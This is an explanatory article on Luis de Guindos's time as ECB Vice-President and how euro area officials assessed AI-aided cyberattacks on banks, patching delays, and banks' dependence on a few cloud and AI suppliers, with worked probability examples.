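# Luis de Guindos on AI, cyber risk and operational resilience in euro area finance

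## De Guindos's role at the ECB and his record on AI and cyber risk

Luis de Guindos is a Spanish economist and former politician who was Vice-President of the European Central Bank (ECB), the central bank of the countries that use the euro, from 1 June 2018 to 31 May 2026. Before that he was Spain's economy minister for more than six years. His earlier posts include running the Spanish and Portuguese business of the investment bank Lehman Brothers from 2006 to 2008, according to *Luis de Guindos*, a short CV from the EU's Single Resolution Board. Boris Vujčić, until then governor of Croatia's central bank, succeeded him on 1 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU.

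De Guindos's work at the ECB involved two risks from AI. Investors had bid up the shares of a few American technology firms on hopes about AI, and a sharp fall in those shares would hurt the European funds that hold them. AI models had also become good at finding software flaws, which helps attackers break into banks' systems. In his forewords and main speeches from 2024 onwards, de Guindos discussed the share prices several times but did not address AI-aided cyberattacks until May 2026, his last month in office.

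### Who did what at the ECB

The ECB's Executive Board has six members, who divide the bank's departments among themselves. Under the ECB's *Distribution of responsibilities among the Members of the Executive Board* (2022), de Guindos was responsible for macroprudential policy and financial stability, along with risk management and administration. Frank Elderson was responsible for all the departments that supervise banks, and Fabio Panetta for the oversight of payment systems and the ECB's own information technology. De Guindos's main duties were much the same at the end of his term, when Brussels Signal's *Croatia’s Vujčić takes over as ECB vice-president* (2026) listed them as macroprudential policy, financial stability and risk management.

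Claudia Buch, a former vice-president of the German central bank, has chaired the ECB's Supervisory Board since January 2024, according to the ECB's *Chair of the Supervisory Board*. Elderson is her deputy, and the other members are four ECB representatives and the national supervisors. The membership list in the ECB's *Supervisory Board* does not include the Vice-President. The board meets every three weeks and sends draft decisions to the Governing Council, the ECB's highest body, and a draft stands unless the Council objects. De Guindos had a say in those decisions as a member of the Governing Council, but the staff who inspected banks' defences against hackers answered to Buch and Elderson.

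### The basic terms, and one bank under attack

Cyber risk is the risk of loss or disruption from attacks on computer systems and data, or from their failure. Operational resilience is a financial firm's ability to keep critical services running through a disruption, or to restore them quickly. The Croatian National Bank's *Systemic risks* (2024) gives the ECB's definition of systemic risk as the risk that financial instability spreads so widely that it impairs the financial system and endangers economic growth and welfare. Banking supervision is the oversight of individual banks' soundness. Macroprudential policy is the monitoring and rule-making that addresses systemic risk. The ECB's *Financial stability and macroprudential policy* gives its overall aim as preserving financial stability.

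An example shows how cyber risk, operational resilience and banking supervision differ. Suppose criminals encrypt a medium-sized bank's systems on a Friday evening and demand money for the key. The bank's cyber risk is the chance of such an attack and the damage it would do. If the bank can pay out wages on Monday morning because it has clean copies of its data and has practised restoring them, it is operationally resilient, even though its defences failed. Asking this particular bank whether those copies exist and work is banking supervision, and Buch's and Elderson's staff should have done so long before the attack.

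If criminals break into a bank through payment software that forty other banks also use, customers of banks that haven't been attacked can start withdrawing their money, and banks can hold back payments to one another. The risk of trouble spreading this way is called systemic risk. Macroprudential work, which was de Guindos's area at the ECB, includes identifying the shared software in advance, working out how its failure would affect all the banks at once, and writing rules to limit the damage.

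In 2024 the ECB's supervisors put 109 of the 113 banks they directly supervise through a cyber resilience stress test, with a more exhaustive analysis for 28 of them. BBVA Research points out that the exercise measured how banks responded to an attack and recovered from it, not whether they could keep attackers out. The results were mainly qualitative, and the ECB gave them to each bank individually. Bank-by-bank results suit a supervisor, but someone in de Guindos's position would also want to know what would happen if twenty of those banks went down at the same time.

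### Whose views are in a Financial Stability Review?

Much of what people attribute to de Guindos on these subjects comes from the Financial Stability Review (FSR), the ECB's twice-yearly report on risks to the euro area financial system. The FSR predates his term, and its November 2024 edition marked its twentieth anniversary. De Guindos signed the foreword, which opens the report and runs to about a page. An unsigned overview follows, in which ECB staff identify three main risks, and then the staff's chapters cover the economy, markets, banks and other financial firms. The report ends with "special features", which are research articles with named authors. A committee of the European System of Central Banks (the ECB plus the national central banks of all EU countries) helps prepare the whole report.

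The forewords are the best evidence of what de Guindos himself thought. Whoever drafted them, he put his name to them, and he or his office had to choose what to include in a single page. The overview is weaker evidence, though it came from the department he oversaw and appeared in a volume he introduced. The special features are the weakest. Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) wrote the FSR's study of AI, *The rise of artificial intelligence*, and its arguments are theirs.

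His speeches and press remarks often repeat the overview, which makes them weaker as separate evidence than they look. When the ECB published the FSR of November 2025, its press release, ECB (2025), quoted him as saying of trade policy that "uncertainty continues to linger, with potential for renewed spikes". The quotation is the opening sentence of the staff overview with one word added. A speech he gave on 17 November, shortly before that FSR came out, also shared with the overview the phrase "market concentration among, and interconnection between, a handful of large US-based tech firms". A speech and an overview that agree this closely should count as one piece of evidence. His interview answers are less polished and probably closer to his own priorities.

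### Two years of forewords and speeches

De Guindos used the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review, May 2024* (2024) mainly to warn about geopolitical tension and about markets that were ignoring it. His only sentence on AI, near the end, introduced the staff study on "the risks and benefits associated with the rise of artificial intelligence" without giving his view of it. He did not mention cyber risk.

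In October 2024 *Cyber risk*, a set of slides by McCaul (2024), one of the ECB's representatives on the Supervisory Board, already described cyberattacks as a significant risk to banks' stability. A month later de Guindos signed the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review, November 2024* (2024). The foreword mentions neither AI nor cyber risk, but in the overview that follows, staff wrote of "the growing threat of cyber risks", which geopolitical trouble could make worse, and of a possible AI-related bubble in asset prices. De Guindos could have raised cyber risk in the foreword, but he was not leaving out a major finding, since the overview gives it only half a sentence.

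US tariffs dominated de Guindos's risk warnings in the spring of 2025. The Reuters report *Trade tensions, debt, market volatility are key risks for euro zone* (Koranyi, 2025) covers his 15 May preview of the next FSR, in which he named those three risks. His foreword to the *Financial Stability Review, May 2025* (ECB, 2025) was limited to tariffs, high valuations and strained public finances, again with no mention of AI or cyberattacks.

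De Guindos returned to AI that autumn in his foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review, November 2025* (2025), where he warned that market sentiment could turn abruptly if technology companies, especially those associated with AI, earned less than investors expected. Euro area funds and insurers would then probably lose money because they hold so many American shares.

He set out the same case at more length in Frankfurt on 17 November. In *Financial stability in the euro area*, de Guindos (2025) named three main vulnerabilities: financial markets prone to sharp falls, weak public finances in some advanced economies, and companies under pressure from tariffs, whose troubles could spread to the banks that lend to them. He discussed AI as part of the market risk, since a shock to the big technology firms' AI-related business could do wide damage. He did not mention cyber risk.

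In that speech, de Guindos discussed private markets, meaning loans to and stakes in companies that do not trade on an exchange. They held over €700 billion in the euro area, against around €30 trillion for the banks. He thought the danger was contained for the time being, but he recalled a lesson from the global financial crisis, that a local shock can become a systemic crisis when something keeps growing and also combines leverage (investing with borrowed money), opacity and complex links to the rest of the system. Apart from the leverage, this is also a fair description of banks' growing dependence on the same few technology suppliers, though de Guindos did not make the comparison.

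The next day, also in Frankfurt, Anneli Tuominen, a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, gave a speech on the topic de Guindos had left out. She delivered *Improving banks' resilience to hybrid threats* (Tuominen, 2025) at a conference on hybrid threats and financial stability. Hybrid threats are hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage and cyberattacks. The timing suggests that de Guindos did not discuss cyber risk because he left that subject to the supervisors.

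This is probably most of the answer, but not all of it, because an attack that takes down many banks at once is a systemic risk, and systemic risk was his job. His own staff had included cyber risk in an FSR a year earlier. He probably also thought the danger less pressing than debt, tariffs and share prices, at least until 2026. But these few texts come from the last two years of his eight-year term, so he may have raised the matter elsewhere.

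De Guindos's approach had not changed by January 2026, when he gave the speech *Monetary policy and financial stability in the euro area* to investors in Madrid (de Guindos, 2026). He spent much of it on geopolitical danger but did not mention state-backed hackers, though they would have fit naturally there. He named stretched valuations, the growing ties between banks and other financial firms, and public debt. He mentioned AI once, listing "setbacks in AI advances with asset price adjustments" among the bad surprises that could upset markets. That concern is about AI disappointing investors, which is a different risk from attackers using AI that works.

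### May 2026

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review, May 2026* (2026), the last of de Guindos's term, is largely about the effects of the war that broke out in the Middle East on 28 February 2026. In his foreword, he wrote that "cybersecurity risks and hybrid threats to critical infrastructure are rising". None of his four previous forewords contained a similar statement.

De Guindos mentioned cyber risk in one sentence of the foreword and attributed it to the "complex geopolitical environment". He mentioned AI there only as a research tool, in a line introducing a special feature that used it to measure sentiment about financial stability. The overview links AI to cyberattacks, but that link should be credited to the staff, who wrote that the possibility of severe and widespread disruption was growing rapidly because AI was increasing the scope and speed of attacks. They singled out new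 frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

The overview's accompanying chart does not fully support this claim. It counts *Financial Times* articles from 2006 to April 2026 that contain words related to cyberattacks and hybrid warfare. This measures how much journalists wrote about attacks, not how many there were, how much harm they did or whether AI had any part in them. The staff also did not include cyber risk among their three headline risks, which were geopolitical tension combined with doubts about public finances, weaknesses among investment funds and other non-banks, and banks' exposure to both. They treated cyber threats as something that makes an already tense situation worse.

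By then the supervisors had gone further in public. Domain-b's *ECB warns banks to prepare for AI-driven cyberattack risks* (2026) reports that on 13 May Elderson urged banks to strengthen their defences against AI-driven attacks and to fix software flaws faster. De Guindos called on banks to invest more in cybersecurity two weeks later, on 27 May. Reuters noted that the ECB had already been questioning banks about their preparations for weeks.

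On 27 May he also looked back on his term in front of the press. Brussels Signal reported that he was proud the euro area had come through it without a major financial stability incident, despite the pandemic, the invasion of Ukraine and the collapse of Credit Suisse. He pressed governments to set up a common European guarantee for bank deposits, which was still missing.

That same day he gave an interview to Andrés Stumpf of the Spanish newspaper *Expansión*, which published it on 31 May, de Guindos's last day in office. Stumpf asked which of the many risks in the new FSR worried him most. In *Interview with Expansión*, de Guindos (2026) was reluctant to pick one. He said the main change in six months was the rise in geopolitical risk. He was also concerned about high market valuations, governments' lack of room to spend, and private credit and equity and their links to banks. He added that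 a financial crisis never comes from a single factor, and that one thing may set it off while others amplify it.

De Guindos did not mention cyberattacks when he described his main worries. Stumpf raised them in the next question, asking whether AI might turn from a promise of productivity into a nightmare. De Guindos first said he expected AI to produce "more winners than losers", then discussed the danger of frontier models in the wrong hands. He evidently took that danger seriously, since he called for more spending on it that same day. A large cyberattack would be a plausible trigger in his scheme of triggers and amplifiers, though he did not say so.

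## How AI changes the cyber threat to banks

De Guindos set out his views on AI-aided attacks on 27 May 2026, to reporters and in the *Expansión* interview. The subject had become urgent because of Mythos, an AI model from the American company Anthropic. According to the BIS, a bank for central banks, Mythos can find flaws in software, write the code to exploit them and carry out multi-step attacks on its own. Anthropic at first gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems before criminals had anything similar.

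Euro area banks did not have access to Mythos. On 13 May Elderson told them that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction", as quoted in Aaj TV's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). By then, large US banks with access were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses. On 26 May Elderson held an online meeting on the problem for more than 300 people from industry, the public sector and trade associations, according to The Star's *ECB hosts online meeting on AI cybersecurity challenge* (2026). De Guindos told reporters the next day that a US bank with access to Mythos had presented at the meeting.

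### De Guindos's argument

Put together, his remarks to reporters and his interview answer make four claims:

1. Frontier models identify weaknesses in computer systems more quickly and accurately.
2. They are dangerous if they fall into the wrong hands.
3. The need for more cybersecurity spending will be "quite structural in the near future", in other words lasting.
4. Banks should therefore invest more, and so should the ECB itself.

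GDN Online quoted him as telling the press that this investment had to be "pervasive" and that small banks needed it as well as large ones. It is unclear whether he meant that the threat or the spending would be structural, but a lasting threat would call for lasting spending.

The other claims alone don't justify the call for more spending. Banks can use frontier models too, so faster discovery of flaws might help them as much as it helps criminals. A bigger budget makes a bank safer only if its security was short of money. De Guindos gave no figures on either point in the interview, but others at the ECB and elsewhere supplied some over the next six months.

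### Why faster attacks matter

If AI helps attackers work faster, they could attack a bank before it has repaired a flaw in its software. Suppose a software company publishes a patch, a small update that repairs a flaw, on 1 March, and a bank takes 20 days to test and install it, finishing on 21 March. Attackers compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw, then build an attack on anyone who has not installed the patch. If this takes them 30 days, their attack is ready on 31 March, ten days after the bank has installed the patch. If an AI model cuts the work to 2 days, the attack is ready on 3 March and the bank is exposed for 18 days.

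The bank patches as fast as before, but it is now open to attack for most of the time it spends patching. Its exposure is the patching time minus the time the attackers need, or zero if the attackers are slower. If attackers need 2 days, patching in 10 days instead of 20 would cut the exposure from 18 days to 8. Cutting the attackers' time from 2 days to an hour would add less than 2 days. Once attackers are this fast, the bank's speed matters far more than further improvements in the attackers' models, at least for flaws that already have a patch.

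Flaws without a patch are worse because banks stay exposed for longer. Researchers who find a serious flaw usually tell the software's maker privately and often give it as long as 90 days to prepare a patch. Suppose attackers find the same flaw on the day the researchers report it, and again need 2 days to build an attack. If the patch comes out on day 90 and the bank installs it on day 110, the bank has been exposed for 108 days. This used to be unlikely because few experts could find such flaws, and doing so took them a lot of work. It becomes more likely if anyone with the right model can find them.

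The number of flaws matters too. Banks rank them by severity and deal with the worst first, which works when only a few are severe. If models turn up hundreds of severe flaws, the queue grows and the 20 days in the example become 30 or 40.

### What the ECB and others found

The May 2026 Financial Stability Review, which de Guindos had just presented, contained little evidence for his claims, since its only data on cyberattacks was a count of newspaper articles.

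A week later, in *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI*, Elderson (2026) told a Goldman Sachs conference in Zurich that tools like Mythos seem to differ from earlier ones in three ways. They find and exploit flaws much faster and on a larger scale, they combine minor flaws into serious attacks, and they work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs. The third ability shortens the time attackers need in the patching example. Elderson expected the cost of finding and exploiting a flaw to fall, "possibly by orders of magnitude", so that many more people could afford a sophisticated attack.

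Elderson offered this as the ECB's current understanding and gave no measurements of what the models could do. The incidents he described are also weak evidence for it, because none involved a model finding a flaw in a bank's software. In 2023 criminals disabled the systems of the New York branch of ICBC, a Chinese bank that is the world's largest by assets, and the bank reportedly had to send a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick to settle its trades. In 2024 the CrowdStrike incident crashed computers in many industries. In the third incident, criminals used AI for fraud, inventing thousands of customers and taking out loans in their names. Elderson also said that no cyber incident had yet threatened the survival of a major bank.

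The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, gave more detail in July, shortly after its formal warning on the same subject. Its paper, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), mostly reasons through how attacks would work and includes three hypothetical scenarios, to which the ESRB attached no probabilities. The ESRB wrote that the time between the first use of a flaw and its widespread, automated use has reportedly shrunk from weeks to hours, but acknowledged that there was little data on how frontier AI models perform in the real world.

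The ESRB's most concrete evidence is a test by the UK's AI Security Institute that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. The attack would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of it on average, or about 11 steps. The newest models in the ESRB's note could complete all 32 on the same budget. Comparing the older models' average with what the newer ones are able to do is a little unfair, but the improvement took only months and is too large for this to explain. The test strongly supports de Guindos's claim about what the models can do, but it is weaker evidence about banks, whose security staff would be trying to stop the attack.

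The ECB returned to the subject on 16 November, after de Guindos had left. *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026), a study by Wendelborn with Sándor Gardó, Benjamin Klaus and Guido Pistorius for that month's FSR, combined records of past attacks with scores from AI cybersecurity tests and comparisons of model costs. Chinese models matched Mythos on the simpler tests within four months of its April release, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). Only the most advanced models could manage the harder tests. The Chinese models are generally much cheaper, and users can often download and modify them, so their makers cannot withdraw a copy from a criminal who has downloaded it.

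This finding updates de Guindos's warning in May about what would happen "if" the models fell into the wrong hands. By August, anyone could probably have obtained some of Mythos's abilities, though not the most dangerous ones.

It is much harder to tell whether criminals have used those abilities against banks. The ECB study's attack records come from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, which covers publicly reported attacks that have a political side or involve critical infrastructure. It leaves out many ransomware attacks carried out only for money, which matter a great deal to banks. The repository also broadened its rules in February 2023, which may explain part of the later rise in its numbers. The ECB has its own figures from banks, and Elderson said they rose sharply until the end of 2024, before Mythos existed. New EU rules then changed which incidents banks must report, so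 the 2025 figures are not comparable with earlier ones. Neither set of figures can show whether AI has made attacks on banks more common.

Officials have nevertheless become more worried. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*, reported that Andrew Bailey of the Financial Stability Board, which brings together authorities from the major economies, had ranked the threat above every other stability concern. In November ECB President Christine Lagarde called it her biggest immediate concern for global finance, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026). Vujčić, de Guindos's successor, spoke of risks with systemic effects in a speech covered by trend.at's *EZB-Vize warnt vor Cyberrisiken durch KI* (2026). In his foreword to the ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026),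 he also listed cyber threats among the risks that come with AI, whereas de Guindos had attributed them to geopolitics in the May foreword. The officials' agreement adds little evidence, since they were probably all reacting to the same few models and tests.

### When do attackers gain more than defenders?

Banks can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems before criminals do, and then repair them. But AI speeds up finding flaws much more than repairing them. Banks have to test a patch before installing it, because a faulty one may stop customers from making payments, whereas criminals can try an attack immediately and lose little if it fails.

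The ESRB lists other reasons why banks are slow. They wait for suppliers to produce patches, they depend on free software whose maintainers cannot keep up, and they run old systems whose designers gave little thought to security. The rules that make banks test changes carefully also slow urgent repairs. The ECB's November study added the price of the best models and the rules on using them. Both the ESRB and the ECB study concluded that all this favours attackers in the short and medium term.

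The ESRB expects defenders to gain the advantage in the longer term, as it says they did after earlier shifts in technology. It gives no date, but it could be right because a flaw is gone once everyone has installed the patch for it, and software makers can check new programs with AI before selling them. Attackers would then be searching code that defenders had already searched with equally good tools. This only works if defenders have the best models at least as early as attackers do and act on what they find, and it fails for old systems that nobody can patch.

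Early access to Mythos therefore gave US banks a large advantage, because they had months to search their own software for flaws before similar models spread. Euro area banks would also have benefited somewhat, because when a US bank finds a flaw in a widely used product, the maker's patch goes to every customer. But US banks would not have searched the software that euro area banks had written for themselves. Each new patch also helped attackers find the flaw it fixed, so banks that were slow to install patches could even have ended up worse off.

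After de Guindos spoke, the providers extended access to some institutions in the EU, though not in every member state. Anthropic then withdrew access to its latest models, citing US export controls. By the time of the ESRB's July note, it had suspended them for all its customers, so US banks had also lost access, though they had already had time to use the models. The November study still listed unequal access among the risks for well-defended banks, which suggests that the gap had not closed overall.

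De Guindos spoke to reporters about spending rather than access to Mythos. Euro area banks could not have bought that access in May at any price, but money could still have helped them patch faster, replace old systems and practise recovering from an attack.

### Is money what banks lack?

The ECB reviews the risks of the banks it supervises every year. Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reported that the 2026 review found deficiencies in cyber security and information and communication technology (ICT) at 92% of lenders, and poor scores at nearly three-quarters. The 92% is a share of banks, not of their systems, and it doesn't measure the chance that an attack would succeed. It probably includes every bank where supervisors found at least one weakness in its technology or cyber defences, so a bank with one overdue repair would count the same as a bank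 without usable backups.

On that reading, 92% is less alarming than it sounds, because a thorough inspector can find something to improve almost anywhere. The poor scores are more worrying, since scores are meant to reflect how serious the problems are. Neither figure shows that banks have become weaker since Mythos appeared, or that the deficiencies come from a lack of money. Both figures probably exclude most of the small banks de Guindos mentioned, because national authorities supervise those directly.

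Some of the supervisors' findings concern management. In the previous year's review, the ECB (2025) told banks to correct problems including the make-up of their governing bodies and their plans for keeping IT running in a crisis. Elderson asked boards to take responsibility for the AI threat themselves instead of leaving it to their security departments. He also reported that, about two years after the 2024 cyber stress test, banks had dealt with almost three-quarters of its findings. Banks were very profitable at the time, as he pointed out. A shortage of money therefore seems unlikely to be the main reason the rest were still open, at least at large banks.

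De Guindos also wanted to make banks more aware of the need to invest. Their risk managers were largely aware of it already. Elderson cited an industry survey from February 2026, before the release of Mythos, in which 86% of chief risk officers called cybersecurity and technology risk a top priority for the coming year, compared with 62% for credit risk, banks' traditional worry. Boards and budget holders may have been less convinced of the need to invest.

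His case is strongest for small banks. Much of the cost of defence, such as specialist staff and software licences, is nearly the same for banks of any size. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a decent defence costs €5 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a bank that earns €5 billion and 10% for one that earns €50 million. Elderson admitted that smaller banks would find it harder to pay for this, but did not accept this as a reason to do less. Attackers also tend to look for easier targets. He said that when banks improved their defences, criminals moved on to other industries. If only the large banks improve now, some attackers will presumably move on to the small ones. The ESRB suggested that banks could share the work by extending their existing joint projects to frontier models, which might help a small bank more than a slightly larger budget would.

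De Guindos also had good reason to include the ECB. Since 2023 its supervisors have rehearsed their response to large cyber incidents, including attacks that also hit the ECB's own systems.

What banks buy matters as much as how much they spend. In the patching example, a better tool for finding flaws gives the bank a longer list of repairs, while automatic testing that cuts the 20 days to 5 would remove 15 of the 18 days of exposure. Rushing can also cause damage. The ESRB cited the CrowdStrike incident as a warning about faulty software, with estimated costs of more than $5 billion for the 500 largest US companies alone. In July, the ECB asked banks for defence plans covering both urgent and longer-term measures, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026). However well a bank spends, it has to wait for its supplier to produce a patch, and many banks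 depend on the same suppliers.

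## Banks' dependence on a few cloud and AI suppliers

A third-party provider is an outside company that supplies a bank with technology such as software, AI models or cloud computing (computers rented over the internet). If a Portuguese bank runs its payment system on one American company's cloud and that cloud fails, the bank's customers cannot pay. The bank can prepare with a backup or a plan for moving to another supplier.

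If a bank shares a cloud provider with forty others and the provider fails, payments stop at all of them at once, and no bank can prevent that by itself. This is concentration risk, which arises when many firms depend on the same few suppliers. The American government could also order an American cloud provider to stop serving Europeans, and banks would then lose a cloud that still works. A better backup at another American company would not solve that political problem.

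Officials often make these points together. Buch, for example, said in November 2025 that many banks use cloud services from a small number of providers outside the EU. The evidence is stronger for some parts of her statement than for others.

### How dependent are the banks?

Cloud services grew from about 4% of banks' IT budgets in 2021 to 17% in 2025, according to *Upgrading banks’ capacity to deal with digital risks* (Tuominen, 2026). Tuominen used this share as a rough measure of banks' reliance on a handful of cloud companies. The increase shows that banks use the cloud much more than they did, though higher prices may explain some of it. It does not show whether banks buy from fewer companies. *Global banking, global risks* (Buch, 2025) notes that nearly all of the 113 banks the ECB supervises directly have outsourced critical functions.

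At the end of 2023, 82% of the critical functions that banks had outsourced were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier, according to the ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025). Banks would also struggle to bring 95% of those functions back in-house. Multiplying the two shares gives about 78% of outsourced critical functions that would be hard both to move and to take back. The average contract also involved four subcontractors, so a bank may depend on companies it did not choose.

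The cost of bad outsourcing has been modest so far. An older ECB survey put banks' losses from unavailable or poor outsourced services at €148 million, according to FStech's *Euro zone banks losing millions due to poor IT outsourcing, ECB finds*. That was 360% more than in 2021, but a few large events caused most of it, so the increase is weak evidence of a trend.

The ECB found that half of banks' spending on critical outside services went to only 30 providers. This is weaker evidence of concentration than it sounds, because the total includes services such as payments and cash management, and technology made up just 47% of the outsourcing budget. The figure also doesn't show how much went to the two or three largest cloud companies. Spending is a poor guide to importance as well, because every bank can use the same free software without it appearing in any budget.

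The share of critical technology contracts with providers outside the EU rose from 22% to 27% in a year. The main countries were the United Kingdom, the United States and India. These figures seem to be based on the provider's location, so they probably leave out American companies that serve European banks through a subsidiary in, say, Ireland. Europe's dependence on American companies is therefore likely to be higher than the figures suggest.

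### The argument of the 2024 study

The Financial Stability Review of May 2024 raised the same concern about AI. Leitner and colleagues argued that one firm's AI problem becomes a problem for the whole system when many financial firms use AI for many tasks and buy it from few suppliers. If only a few banks use AI, or if many use it but buy from different companies, a fault stays local.

When both conditions hold, the supplier becomes a single point of failure, and an outage or a hack there affects all its customers. Banks that have replaced staff with AI would suffer more, since they would have fewer people to do the work by hand. Banks that use the same AI model could also make the same mistakes. If a popular model underestimates the risk of lending to restaurants, every bank that relies on it will lend restaurants too much, and there will be no outage to alert them to the problem. This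 second risk is much smaller with cloud computing.

The study also warned about banks that are too big to fail, meaning their collapse would do so much harm that governments feel obliged to rescue them. Large banks have the data and money to adopt AI, while some smaller ones may fall behind and close, leaving fewer and larger banks. An AI supplier that most banks could not replace might put governments in a similar position, although the study applied the argument only to banks.

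Leitner and colleagues acknowledged that they had little evidence, and described discussions of the subject as "largely based on conjecture". Their main evidence of concentration was that four companies had raised just over half of the private investment in large AI start-ups by the end of 2023. This figure measures investment rather than what banks bought. Banks had barely begun to use generative AI, which produces text and images.

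Evidence that banks use AI widely has since become stronger. In November 2025 Tuominen said that 88% of the banks the ECB directly supervises used AI in some way, mostly for fraud and cybercrime detection, marketing, customer support and credit scoring. But the figure doesn't distinguish a bank with one fraud-detection tool from a bank that uses AI in every department.

There is less new evidence about suppliers. In November 2026, the ECB published another study of AI adoption, which found that firms using the same technology could share its risks even if they used it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For example, a bank's credit scoring and an investment fund's research tool might both run on the same model. Two and a half years after its first study, the ECB still called for better data on which firms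 use which technology.

The 2024 study mentioned that banks could reduce this dependence by building on freely available models. This has become more realistic now that capable Chinese models can be downloaded. A bank that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't need the developer to keep a service running, but its model still has the same flaws as every other downloaded copy.

### Ten banks, one supplier

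Shared suppliers matter even if they are no less reliable than separate ones. Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of a serious outage in any year. The expected number of bank outages is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years on average, whether or not the banks share a supplier. But if they do share one, a single failure at the supplier can cause outages at many banks at once.

| Arrangement | Expected bank outages a year | Chance that at least one bank fails | Chance that all ten fail |
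|---|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated systems | 0.1 | 9.6% | 1 in 10^20 |
| Two unrelated suppliers, five banks each | 0.1 | 2% | 1 in 10,000 |
| One shared supplier | 0.1 | 1% | 1 in 100 |

If the ten banks use unrelated systems, the chance that all of them have an outage in the same year is 0.01 to the power of ten, effectively zero. If they share one supplier, any outage hits all ten. Outages become rarer, but customers can no longer turn to another bank when theirs stops working. A supervisor who checks the banks one at a time would find the same 1% risk at each bank in all three rows. Someone has to look at all ten together to see the difference, which is a macroprudential task.

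Real banks share only some of their risks. Around one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with a third-party provider, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026), which reports on the ECB's November study of AI and cybersecurity. If a fifth of each bank's 1% risk came from one supplier that all ten used, the chance of all ten failing together would be about 1 in 500. That is still too high to ignore, though it may be an overestimate because trouble at a supplier often affects only some of its customers.

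### The attack on ION

Something like this happened on a small scale in 2023. On 31 January a criminal group called LockBit attacked ION, whose software banks and brokers use to process trades in derivatives, which are contracts such as futures and options whose value depends on the price of something else. LockBit used ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays.

The attack affected 42 of ION's clients, including the Dutch bank ABN AMRO and Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo. Some firms had to go back to processing trades by hand. The American futures regulator had to delay its weekly report on traders' positions for about three weeks because brokers could not send it reliable data.

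The attack hit ION rather than the banks, so better defences at the banks would not have kept ION's software running. ION was also not one of the giant cloud companies that officials usually have in mind, and a list of the suppliers on which banks spend most could easily have missed it.

The ION disruption did not become systemic, as the US Treasury said at the time. Exchanges stayed open, and ION's software did a fairly narrow job that staff could do slowly by hand for a while. Staff could not process millions of card payments by hand. The case is good evidence that one supplier can disrupt many firms at once, but not that the result would be a financial crisis. According to EconoTimes, the ECB's November study acknowledged that no cyber incident has become systemic in the euro area's banking system.

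### Shared software

That study cited NotPetya as one of the few real examples of a major cyber crisis. In 2017 the malware spread from an update to Ukrainian accounting software and disabled companies around the world. Many of them shared no suppliers except the makers of ordinary software.

*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a June 2026 IMF staff note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, argues that AI threatens financial stability mainly by increasing the scale of attacks, not by creating new kinds. Banks, exchanges and payment systems use many of the same operating systems, cloud platforms and free software components. If AI helps attackers find a flaw in one of these, they can quickly use it against many institutions. The note treats dependence on the same providers as a separate channel of risk.

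The IMF note's argument weakens the case for spreading banks among more suppliers. In the table, using two suppliers cuts the chance that all ten banks fail from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, but only if the suppliers fail for unrelated reasons. If both clouds contain the same flawed component, one attack can take down both. Adrian and colleagues therefore put much of their emphasis on recovering quickly and on limiting how far an intruder can get, for example by dividing a network into sealed sections.

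Their note relies more on argument than on measurement. The two disruptions it cites as having spilled into core markets, at the Bank of England in 2023 and in the Eurosystem's TARGET settlement services in February 2025, were technical failures, not AI-aided attacks. The note also suggests that AI works less well against custom-built systems, but says elsewhere that it can find flaws in specialised code. If the first point is right, banks' old custom-built systems give them a little protection that they would lose by switching to standard software.

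### Are large suppliers safer?

A large cloud company can afford better security staff than almost any bank. The ECB (2025) described cloud services as more secure and resilient than banks' internal systems in its guide to cloud outsourcing, but noted that the market is highly concentrated. In a November 2026 study, it added that large providers may have privileged access to frontier AI models and the skill to use them to defend their customers.

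Incident figures give this some support. EU financial firms recorded 3,386 major technology incidents in 2025, and 68.9% of them did not start at a third-party provider, according to Risk.net's article *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*. Among banks, Tuominen traced 38% of the major incidents to changes in IT, such as a new system or an update. But the figures don't show how many incidents banks would have had if they had kept everything in-house, and they count an incident that affects one bank the same as one that affects fifty.

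Suppose ten banks move from separate systems to one shared supplier, which cuts each bank's risk of an outage from 1% a year to 0.1%. Each bank is better off, but whether the financial system is better off depends on how much more harm an outage does when it hits all ten at once. If one bank's outage does 1 unit of harm, the expected harm with separate systems is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year. With the shared supplier, expected harm falls to 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 if a joint outage does 50 times as much harm as a single bank's, but rises to 1 if it does 1,000 times as much. In this example, the two arrangements break even when a joint outage does 100 times as much harm.

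Nobody has a good estimate of that number, and it surely differs between services. It should be low for software that schedules staff meetings and very high for payments. It is also high for clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades. An outage at a single clearing house can disrupt a whole market, so it makes sense that those in the EU have come under pressure to use more than one cloud company (Alexander, 2026, *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors*). An ordinary bank has little reason to pay for this itself, because most of the benefit goes to others.

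### De Guindos on European independence

De Guindos (2026), in *Interview with El País*, said that Europe had finally understood that it needed to be more independent. He said this started with defence but was widening to "everything to do with technology, means of payment, the cloud and artificial intelligence". He was answering Amanda Mars of the Spanish newspaper, who had asked whether the old world order had ceased to exist under Donald Trump. The interview took place on 30 April 2026 and was published on 3 May.

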